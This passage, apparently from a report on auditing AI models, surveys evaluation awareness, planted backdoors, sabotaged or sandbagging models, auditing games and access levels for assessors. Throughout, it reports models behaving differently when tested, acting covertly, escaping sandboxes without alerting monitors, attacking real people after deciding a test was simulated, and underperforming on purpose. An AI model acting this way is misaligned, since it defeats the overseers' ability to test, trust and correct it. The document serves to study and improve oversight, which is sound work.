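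The road tests showed that the cars emitted more on the road than in the laboratory, but not why. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. It admitted that the cars had software to detect emissions tests only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the test-detecting software.

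The EPA then announced that it would add tests without telling manufacturers what they were, and from 2017 the European Union required new car models to have their emissions measured on the road.

The researchers who tested Volkswagen's cars had two advantages that an assessor of a hosted language model lacks. They could drive a car without Volkswagen's involvement, whereas every query to a hosted model goes through the developer's servers. They could also measure the exhaust with an instrument, whereas a person has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is misleading.

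### Behaviour that someone has planted

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their rule as software, which an investigator could in principle read. Training can put a similar rule into a model's weights, where it isn't written as a line of code. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain planted behaviour that no efficient series of queries can find. Lamerton and Roger reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) that standard query-only audits missed a narrow hidden loyalty in language models.

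A developer can honestly deny knowing of a fault in its model, because outsiders may have introduced the fault through the training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how such tampering works and gives a 2025 case in which a security researcher did it to DeepSeek R1 through public code repositories. The paper recommends combining tests of the model with audits of the training data, protection of the developer's computers and monitoring in use.

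### Evaluation awareness

A language model can also detect on its own that a scenario looks artificial. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It matters to an assessor if the model then behaves differently.

Models now very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

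A model may consider whether it is being tested without acting on its conclusion. To check whether Mythos 5.2 acted on it, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine the model's internal activity during automated audits. A judge linked signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices changed the model's behaviour. Without the direction and size of the effect, a reader can't correct the audit's results for it.

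Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a joint experiment with OpenAI that estimated how reasoning about being tested affects the behavior of OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed passages about being in a test from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

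These figures are far from the worst case in the belief example. Even with its test-aware reasoning intact, o3 acted covertly in more than one run in eight, so an assessor would have found the problem quickly. The danger was that the assessor would underestimate how often o3 acted covertly, because the measured rate was little more than half the rate without that reasoning.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, draws a stronger conclusion. In May 2026 it said that evaluators must assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects the results of every black-box test. Apollo is an outside evaluator asking for more access, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it has also applied the same caution to its own work. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by Ivanov, Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the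 model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think its results provided much evidence.

Apollo's assumption is a sensible rule for what an assessor may certify, but it goes beyond the evidence as a description of all tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was false.

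That may explain a result from the same month that seems to point the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated and added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, but for the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line told the model what the test was about as well as that it was a test. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that an assessor can't assume a reassuring result for one version of a model will hold for the next.

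A model can also behave worse because it believes its situation is simulated. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

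Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training had improved the models or the models had recognised the test. Both explanations predict the same good results, so the results alone cannot distinguish a policy that behaves well in general from one that behaves well only when tested.

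### Testing with real requests

An assessor can draw test inputs from real use, as in the road tests. If the assessor replays a customer's actual question to a chatbot, nothing in the question can reveal that it is a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes a method called deployment simulation, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

Testing with recorded requests works best for single questions. An agent that books travel or edits files also needs websites and colleagues that respond, so the assessor has to imitate them or let the agent act on the real ones. Each imitation may contain a cue that it is a test. Recorded requests also cover only conditions that have already occurred, so they may never trigger a fault that depends on next year's date or an unusual customer. The records belong to the developer or the operator, who may have good privacy reasons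 not to share them.

An assessor can test a policy unannounced by sending queries through ordinary accounts, as in checks of a model's identity. This removes signs of testing outside the questions, but the questions themselves can still look like test questions. An assessor also can't run such tests before release, when a regulator may most want an answer, and an unannounced test of a dangerous action could do real damage.

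### Learning from incidents

Reports of failures in service come from the conditions the assessor cares about, but they arrive only after the harm, and only if somebody notices it. Suppose one failure in 100 leads to a report. A million uses without a report then give a 95% upper limit of 0.03% on the failure probability, compared with 0.0003% if every failure led to a report.

Even a developer searching its own records can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations that were wrongly connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While assembling material for METR, it discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained the fourth case. It then searched about 481 million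 transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

Automatic monitors also miss some misbehaviour. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (an environment meant to restrict what a model can reach), 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor with access only to its actions. For earlier models the figure was below 15%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, so a lack of alerts is better evidence that a model has not misbehaved in complicated ways than that it has not misbehaved in simple ones.

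### Looking inside the model

The remaining option is to examine more than the model's behaviour. Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators receive the raw chain of thought, the activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions of it with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to run tests with the model's internal signs of test awareness suppressed, where the developer can do this. Some developers now grant deeper access voluntarily. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publish the limits of what they could examine.

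Reading the chain of thought helps only if the model writes down what matters. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, as Apollo reports it, the model mentioned being in a test 0.8% of the time, while methods that read its activations found unspoken awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time. Models may also come to need written reasoning less. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student about six minutes.

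Activations are harder to interpret than text. Santos-Grueiro trained open models to stop a *probe*, a small classifier that reads activations, from telling tests from real use. The training reduced the conditional failures planted for the experiment. In some cases the failures disappeared while the probe could still tell tests from use, so detecting that distinction in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model acts on it. The model may also store the distinction in a form that the probe can't read, so finding nothing doesn't prove that the distinction is gone. Auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw and another looks for it, give a better idea of how much such tools help.

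## How much access to internals improves detection

An assessor who has a model's weights can search for failures more efficiently, train the model further and study how it arrives at its answers. Casper and colleagues argue against query-only audits for these reasons, and because the developer's records allow better-targeted tests. Since 2025, several groups have tested such claims by planting flaws in models and measuring which kinds of access help auditors find them. More access helped in some experiments, but in others queries worked as well or better.

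### What an assessor could do with the weights

Suppose an assessor wants to find a small change to a photograph that makes an image classifier fail. With queries alone, the simplest method is to nudge each pixel value in turn, which takes more than 150,000 queries for a single step of the search on a VGG16 image. With access to the weights, one backward pass through the network computes how the output changes with every pixel value, using about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. Better query methods need fewer queries, but Casper and colleagues regard many of them as inefficient versions of white-box methods. Attackers can also use an open model's gradients to develop a prompt and then try it on a closed model, which is how several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began.

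Gradients help less with text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. Casper and colleagues accept that hand-written prompts and other query-only methods can compete with gradient searches on text. But gradient searches tend to produce unintelligible strings that no person would think of trying, so an assessor who relies on queries will probably miss the failures those strings trigger.

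An assessor with the weights can also change the activations directly instead of searching for a text that changes them. If the model still behaves safely, this is stronger evidence of safety than a failed search for such a text, because it covers internal states for which nobody has found a prompt. As with proofs about embeddings, though, a failure may occur only in a state that no real text produces.

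Further training can uncover abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed, since a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's refusals.

Casper and colleagues illustrate what interpretability could add with the example of a chatbot that may pander to its users' politics. An assessor with query access can compare the chatbot's answers to conservative and liberal users, but only on the questions tried. Finding that no classifier could recover the user's politics from the model's activations would be better evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander. But a capable model will probably represent what the user has just told it, so assessors may rarely get this result.

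The developer's records help the assessor decide what to test. For instance, if an unrepresentative group of people graded the training answers, the assessor can test for the biases that group was likely to pass on.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind test run at Anthropic in 2025. Language models often learn from a *reward model*, a second model that scores their answers in place of human graders. The researchers invented 52 faults of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these faults as real, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It began to exploit the other five as well, which suggests that it had learned to please reward models in general. The researchers also trained it not to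 reveal this when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | Access | What it used | Hours of work | Hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 | Found |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder and queries | 31 | Found |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Queries and keyword search | 10 | Found |
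| 4 | API only | Queries | More than 70 | Not found |

A *sparse autoencoder* splits a model's activations into a large number of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. A researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, looked at which features became active, and found one for reward-model faults. The training texts that activated it most strongly led to the planted documents.

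Team 4 consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic. They could send inputs to the model and read its outputs, but did not have its weights or any training data. They identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause.

Team 3 succeeded without using the model's weights, though it had access to them. Its decisive advantage over Team 4 was access to the training data. Its members wrote the opening words of the model's answers and let it continue, a technique called *prefilling*, and some of the continuations mentioned reward models. The team found the planted documents by searching the training data for two fictional names, and was about to search for "reward model".

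Team 1's success is also weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks. Marks and colleagues later entered the same sentence into a small search program that had no access to the model, and one of the planted documents ranked 20th in the results. The sparse autoencoder worked in some cases where the search failed, for example when the researchers started from a recipe with misplaced chocolate instead of a description of the problem. But no team had the weights without the training data, so we can't tell from the game how much access to the weights alone helps.

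Team 4 could have succeeded in principle. The model describes the faults in detail when asked about the fictional Oxford study that first described them, but the team never learned of the study.

### What the training record adds

Team 4 also couldn't rule out that someone had trained the model to show each odd behaviour. Access to the training data would often have settled this, because the data contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

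Lamerton and Roger found that access to training data gave a similar advantage on the models with a hidden loyalty that query-only audits had missed. Telling the auditors what activates the loyalty didn't help. When they knew instead which politician the models favour, the best of five standard techniques succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model. Lamerton and Roger also had a language model screen samples of the training data for worrying conversations. It picked out planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the data, although it raised more false alarms at that proportion.

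Both experiments made the training record unusually informative. In the Anthropic game, one document in 10,000 explicitly stated the secret, and Marks and colleagues doubt that keyword searches would work on real training data. The auditors also received genuine data, whereas a dishonest developer could remove the incriminating part before handing over the rest. A developer can't remove the evidence from the weights in this way, because they must encode any flaw in the trained model's behaviour. The training record is therefore easier to falsify than the weights, although it is also easier to read. A customer with a hash can check the weights, but can't use it to check that the record is complete.

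### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Four teams are too few to rank auditing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of people, and ran it 16 times on each of 56 models with each of 13 sets of tools. Each model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained for the study to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. At the end of each run, the investigator named up to ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right.

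With ordinary chat alone, the success rate was 35.5%. The best tools also needed only queries. The rate rose to 58.0% with *scaffolded text completion*, in which a helper model writes many unfinished texts and the tested model continues them outside the usual chat format. A related tool that prefills the tested model's answers reached 51.6%, and another that makes the model write the user's messages reached 53.2%.

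The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, steering (pushing the activations in a chosen direction) and *activation oracles*, models trained to describe another model's activations in words. How much these tools helped depended on how the tested model was trained. The researchers taught some models a behaviour through documents describing it and others through example conversations. They also trained each model, either mildly or more strongly, not to disclose the behaviour.

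| Behaviour learned from | Training against disclosure | Average effect of white-box tools | Effect of scaffolded query tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% with text completion |
| Example conversations | Milder | Almost none, at about 34% | Modest gain |
| Documents | Stronger | Success fell by 3.5 points | 82.6% with text completion |
| Example conversations | Stronger | Success fell by 3.8 points | Gain of at most 2.1 points |

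Text completion probably works well on models trained on documents because they have learned to write such documents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training against disclosure, these models also disclosed their behaviour on about 51% of probing prompts, compared with 9% for models trained on conversations.

White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. Scaffolded prefilling did slightly better, at 15. Another model gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped to uncover this. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, it wrote messages in which users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then tried such messages itself and found the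 favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

Some tools misled the investigator. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. With this tool, the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

These figures measure how often the investigator found a flaw, but not how often it would report one in a sound model, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. The investigator also had ten guesses per model, and one correct guess counted as a success. A regulator couldn't act on ten reported flaws when at most one is likely to be real.

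### Models that hide what they can do

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability in a test, for example so that a model with dangerous skills appears harmless. One team at the UK AI Security Institute prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a secret password. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A second team had to identify the sandbagging models.

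In the first phase, this team spent 160 hours on the models. It had the weights and could read the activations, but the rules barred it from training the models or using gradients. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models. The table shows how strongly the team suspected each model of sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After the first phase | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
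| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Sound | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the team was right only about Oak. It wrongly declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy. It was also 95% confident that Yew was cheating, although Yew was a copy of the small model the team used as its trusted reference, with added layers that did not change its behaviour. Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its confidence because the rules required at least 90% for an accusation to count as correct, but it still accused all three sound models.

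The auditors had relied mainly on reading the models' answers and trying different prompts. This failed on Cedar because the other team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The activations gave a better clue. The auditors trained probes to detect when a model was playing a dishonest character, and only Cedar scored consistently high across many tests. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and Maple's scores looked high only because the auditors had compared them with a small, unrepresentative set of conversations. The probes didn't work at all on Oak. The auditors couldn't tell the real signal from the false alarms, so they gave the probes little weight.

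The rules also favoured the probes, because the team that prepared the models was allowed to train them to defeat query-based methods but not methods that read activations. A developer who wanted to deceive an assessor could train a model to defeat both.

Further training was the most useful method. The auditors repeatedly trained Cedar on one correct solution to a test problem. Its performance rose sharply, as one would expect if it already had the ability. The same method would have raised Oak's score on hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the auditors ran out of time to try it.

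A higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. Baobab gained 10 points on science questions after training on one example, and the trusted reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. The auditors stopped each training run where the score was highest, which may explain part of these gains, because picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates the improvement.

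For some purposes, it doesn't matter why a model performs poorly. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack can train it on a solved example and then measure what it can do. But this requires a correct solution, which may not exist for open-ended tasks. The regulator also needs permission to train the model, and the AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that outside testers don't always have such access.

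### Queries alone on small networks

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, kept the auditor and its computing tools the same and changed only whether it could see the weights. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks had a planted relationship, such as a risk that rose only when two lab values were both high, and others had none.

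GPT-6 Astra could write short programs to analyse each network. In some runs, the programs had access to the weights, and in others they could only request predictions. Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and all 12 without them, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Its estimates of the relationships' strength were also similar with and without the weights.

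Liu and Yang also trained a network on data that was missing many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families take dying patients home. The auditor found the affected group in all three runs with access to the weights and all three without. On a network trained on complete data, it raised one false alarm, in a run with access to the weights.

These networks are easy to explore with queries. The largest has 20 inputs, which form 190 pairs. Testing all combinations of ten values per input for every pair takes only 19,000 predictions, and the output changes smoothly between those points. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Liu and Yang's result is therefore encouraging for hospitals that can only query a vendor's risk model, but it doesn't extend to chatbots.

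### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Someone who trusts one version of a language model can narrow the search by looking at what changed in the next version. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, trained copies of a small model, Gemma 3 270M, to write code. Some copies had a backdoor that sent web requests to a different address when the prompt contained a secret phrase. A script compared each copy's weights with the original's and listed the words the changes affected most. A language model then read this list and a description of what the update was supposed to do.

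This comparison of weights found 40 of 47 backdoors and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean updates. A method that needs less compute found 46 of the 47 by running the old and new models on six ordinary tasks and listing the tokens that had become more likely. This presumably worked because the training had slightly raised the probability of the wrong address even without the secret phrase, which the customer doesn't know. For *adapters*, which add small matrices to the original weights without changing them, the comparison of weights found none of 48 backdoors and the comparison of outputs found 41.

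If backdoors are rare, even the 2.2% false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged updates are good. If one update in 100 had such a backdoor, the weight comparison would flag about 85 bad updates and 217 good ones in every 10,000.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, also found that internals added little to a comparison of outputs. Their altered models inserted biased content into one kind of task, such as writing verse, without needing a secret phrase. Comparing the old and new models' token probabilities identified the affected task at least as well as comparing their internal states, and the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position were enough. However, the method can only identify the affected task if it is among the candidates tested. Both studies also assume that the assessor has an earlier version to compare with, which an outside assessor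 of a new frontier model may not have.

Reading the raw weights without any such aid is much harder. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), GPT-6 Astra received the weights of two small language models as plain text and couldn't run any programs. In all ten runs, it flagged the model that researchers had poisoned throughout training. When they poisoned the model after training instead, GPT-6 Astra flagged it in seven of ten runs. Random guessing between the two models would do at least that well about 17% of the time. The inspecting models in these tests could often tell which model was suspicious, but not what was wrong with it.

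### Why the results differ

How much access to internals helps depends partly on how often the flaw affects ordinary answers. In AuditBench, the investigator reliably noticed flattery and self-promotion through chat alone, because the models with those flaws showed them in almost every conversation, so access to internals could add little. Access can help more when the outputs contain no clue, as with Cedar, or when a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

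Auditors also do much better when they know what kind of flaw to look for. In the audit of stroke models, Liu and Yang's prompt specified groups of patients whose predicted risk was too high or too low. Given the same task, a script found the group of women farmers in under a second, though it put the age limit at 70 instead of 65. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes games in which auditors with hints identified the compromised image network every time, and effective audits of language models depended on hints. An outside assessor of a chatbot usually has no hint, and the training record may be the best place to get one.

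How much an assessor can learn from a model's weights depends on the model's size. Without computing tools, GPT-6 Astra recovered planted relationships in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On a network with 3,457 weights and with the same instructions, it recovered the combined effect of two laboratory values in only one of three runs. The models in AuditBench are about 20 million times larger than that. Nobody can read so many weights directly, so the assessor depends on tools like sparse autoencoders and learns only what they extract.

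The quality of the tools can matter more than the type of access, so an assessor who finds nothing may have had enough access but used it badly. AuditBench's investigator did no better with plain text completion than with chat, but much better when a helper model prepared the texts. In two thirds of the runs where the plain tool was available, the investigator never used it. Instructions had a similarly large effect on Liu and Yang's auditor. With only the weights and a one-sentence general instruction, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 requests to audit or repair a network, often arguing that the task had no unique answer. After the researchers added a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and continue, it declined none of 24.

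The experiments therefore support a narrower claim than Casper and colleagues make. Assessors who can only query a language model will miss some hidden flaws that assessors with more access can find. The clearest gains came from access to training data and from permission to train the model further. Reading weights or activations helped in particular cases, but no experiment here shows that it reliably beats well-designed queries.

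### Planted and natural flaws

Researchers planted the flaws in all these studies because they otherwise couldn't tell whether an auditor was right. Natural flaws may be harder or easier to find.

Natural flaws may be harder to detect than planted ones, partly because researchers usually plant a flaw with a short burst of training on one subject. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports an argument that such models are unrealistically easy to detect. Their activations differ from the original model's in ways that point to the subject of the extra training, even on unrelated text. A natural flaw may instead come from many small influences spread throughout training, with no document that describes it and no clean earlier version of the model to compare with. This would weaken white-box tools and searches of the training data the most.

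Researchers often train their models to conceal the flaw, which makes it harder for auditors with query access to find. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident may show it openly or admit to it when asked. Taylor and colleagues add that a naturally sandbagging model might have to reason about when to underperform, and an assessor could read that reasoning. Their own models produced no such reasoning because they had learned to underperform directly. But training may remove a password lock more easily than it would remove a model's own reasons for underperforming.

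Liu and Yang's missing deaths are the closest to a natural flaw, because Liu and Yang altered the records rather than the network, which then learned the error as it would in a hospital. But the patients were simulated, and the missing deaths were in a group defined by three simple facts. Real records are likely to contain several overlapping errors, and auditors would have no clean network to compare against when looking for wrong predictions.

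## Choosing the access to ask for, and what current rules provide

Assessors rarely need everything a developer has, and each extra item takes up the developer's staff time or puts a secret at risk. Assessors should therefore base their request on the claim they want to support. The table lists six kinds of claim and the least access that can support each one.

| Claim | Least access that can be enough | What the assessor does with it |
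|---|---|---|
| Average performance: a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly | Queries | Grades its answers to a random sample of real questions |
| Rare failure: fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous | Queries | Grades about 3,000 answers and finds no failure |
| Worst case over a set: no load between 0 and 1 changes the tilt by more than 1 degree | Readable weights of a small network | Runs a verification tool |
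| Hidden capability: a model can't help with a cyberattack | Queries and permission to train the model further | Trains it on solved examples, then tests it again |
| Hidden objective: a model has no secret loyalty | Queries and searchable training data, which may still not be enough | Traces odd behaviour back to its source |
| Honesty of the developer's report | The result of every test case and the right to rerun a random few, or internal records if the claim is about the company's conduct | Compares the report with what lies behind it |

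Queries are enough to estimate an average or a failure rate only if the policy behaves the same way in testing as in use, and customers get the policy that the assessor tested. As the limit on the failure rate gets stricter, checking it also takes too many queries to be practical, unless the assessor can make failures more common on purpose. For a language model, that usually requires access to its internals.

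No known form of access guarantees that an assessor will find a hidden objective, although access to training data helped in the auditing games.

Refuting a claim takes less access than supporting it. For example, a customer with an ordinary account can refute the claim that a chatbot never gives dangerous answers by recording a single one.

The operator of the antenna controller might require that no tilt change exceeds 1 degree and that coverage fails in fewer than 1% of hours. The operator needs readable weights to prove the tilt limit, but only queries and a realistic simulator to test coverage. It doesn't need the training logs for either, and it could offer to run the proof on the vendor's premises so that the weights never leave.

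### Two scales from January 2026

Assessors and developers usually negotiate access item by item. Charnock and colleagues propose three standard access levels, AL1 to AL3, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. Each higher level includes everything in the one below.

| Level | What the assessor can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
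| AL1 | Query it before release, including versions without safety training; read its raw chain of thought; switch off its filters | System prompt, tools, sensitive topics in the training data, performance of the safety filters | At least 20 |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it on the assessor's own data, change how it samples words, see token probabilities | How the company ran its own evaluations, and non-public settings | At least 20 |
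| AL3 | Read and change its activations, use gradients, fine-tune it with a custom loss function | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 |

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a large jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release the model depends on the result. They think the leading companies could already offer AL2. But the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, which is too short even for AL1.

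The meanings of the labels have already started to vary. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the same three levels but puts the system prompt and the raw chain of thought in AL2. A contract that promises "AL1 access" should therefore also list what the assessor may do.

The other scale describes how much confidence an audit can give. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The costs are their own rough estimates, which they call very uncertain.

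| Level | Length | Typical access | What the audit could detect | What it could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chains of thought, some documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews | Cherry-picked results, and company rules that staff ignore | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
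| AAL-3, high | Several years | All weights and training data, records of computing use, any member of staff | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

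Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing, though heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

The numbers on the two scales don't correspond. An assessor with full AL3 access to one model for five weeks would still be far from AAL-3, which requires years of monitoring and covers the whole company. Brundage and colleagues insist on this wider scope because an accurate audit of one model can still mislead. For example, a company's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal model with broader permissions is not. The wider scope makes sense for a frontier developer, but an operator buying an antenna controller has little need for it.

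### Giving deeper access safely

Some of the most useful access is also the riskiest for developers. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the defence think tank RUSI with support from Google, consulted 39 experts and rated the security risks of different types of access. They rated permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous overall, because a malicious user could remove its safeguards or plant a backdoor. They also gave access to training data a high rating for the risk that a competitor could use it to reconstruct the model's abilities. Queries and test results got some of the lowest ratings, although queries can still help someone train an imitation of the model. They describe the ratings as indicative.

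The assessor can get much of the benefit of deeper access without holding a copy of the model or its training data. To look for a hidden ability, the assessor can send training examples to the developer, which uses them to train a copy of the model on an isolated server, lets the assessor query that copy and then deletes it. To look for the source of an odd behaviour, the assessor needs to search the training data but doesn't need a copy of the data.

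Restricted interfaces of this kind take engineers' time to build, and the assessor has to trust that the server is searching the complete data. The developer may also see every query. Brundage and colleagues want test environments in which the company can't watch or influence the tests, since it could otherwise train its next model to pass them. In one trial, Anthropic and the UK's AISI used software from OpenMined to run evaluations in secure enclaves, which kept each side's material private. The trial covered only small systems not in commercial use.

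Developers can protect documents with reading rooms, escorts and accounts that expire. When companies planning a merger need to examine each other's secrets, they often use a "clean team", whose members may read the confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. An AI developer could likewise show its training methods to two members of an audit team, who would report only their conclusions, though the other auditors would have to trust those two.

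On-site work allows much broader access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes an arrangement for METR staff to use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Company equipment makes it harder for files to leak, but it may also let the company see what the assessors are examining.

In a staged release, assessors and a limited group of users get the model before everyone else. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, for example, vets security researchers before letting them use models with fewer restrictions. A staged release gives people more time to find problems but delays sales. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much during 20 working days of testing that the company releases a different version from the one assessors tested.

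Contracts cover what technical controls can't. Hurel and colleagues recommend clauses on destroying data, reporting breaches, and telling the developer within a fixed number of hours about any dangerous ability found. A contract lets the developer claim damages after a leak but can't make stolen weights secret again.

Developers can reasonably object that assessors may have weaker security than they do. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it regards both incidents as near misses and has increased its spending on security. These incidents are a good reason for a developer to keep its weights and documents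 on its own machines, but a weaker reason to stop assessors from examining them there.

The other objection is cost. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard terms, so that lawyers don't have to negotiate each evaluation from scratch, and having one staff member coordinate the evaluation. These steps would reduce the cost but not remove it, particularly for a small vendor with no security team.

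If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, with an independent body to settle disputes. This inference should be limited. A vendor may refuse to show its weights simply because it fears theft, so the refusal is poor evidence of a flaw, but it leaves any claim that depends on the weights unsupported.

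### What assessors can obtain in December 2026

Most outside assessors have no legal right to the access described so far. The table compares the main arrangements for frontier models.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Access owed | Who sees the findings | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, official evaluations | The European Commission | The model, through an interface or other technical means, including source code | The Commission, under confidentiality rules | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
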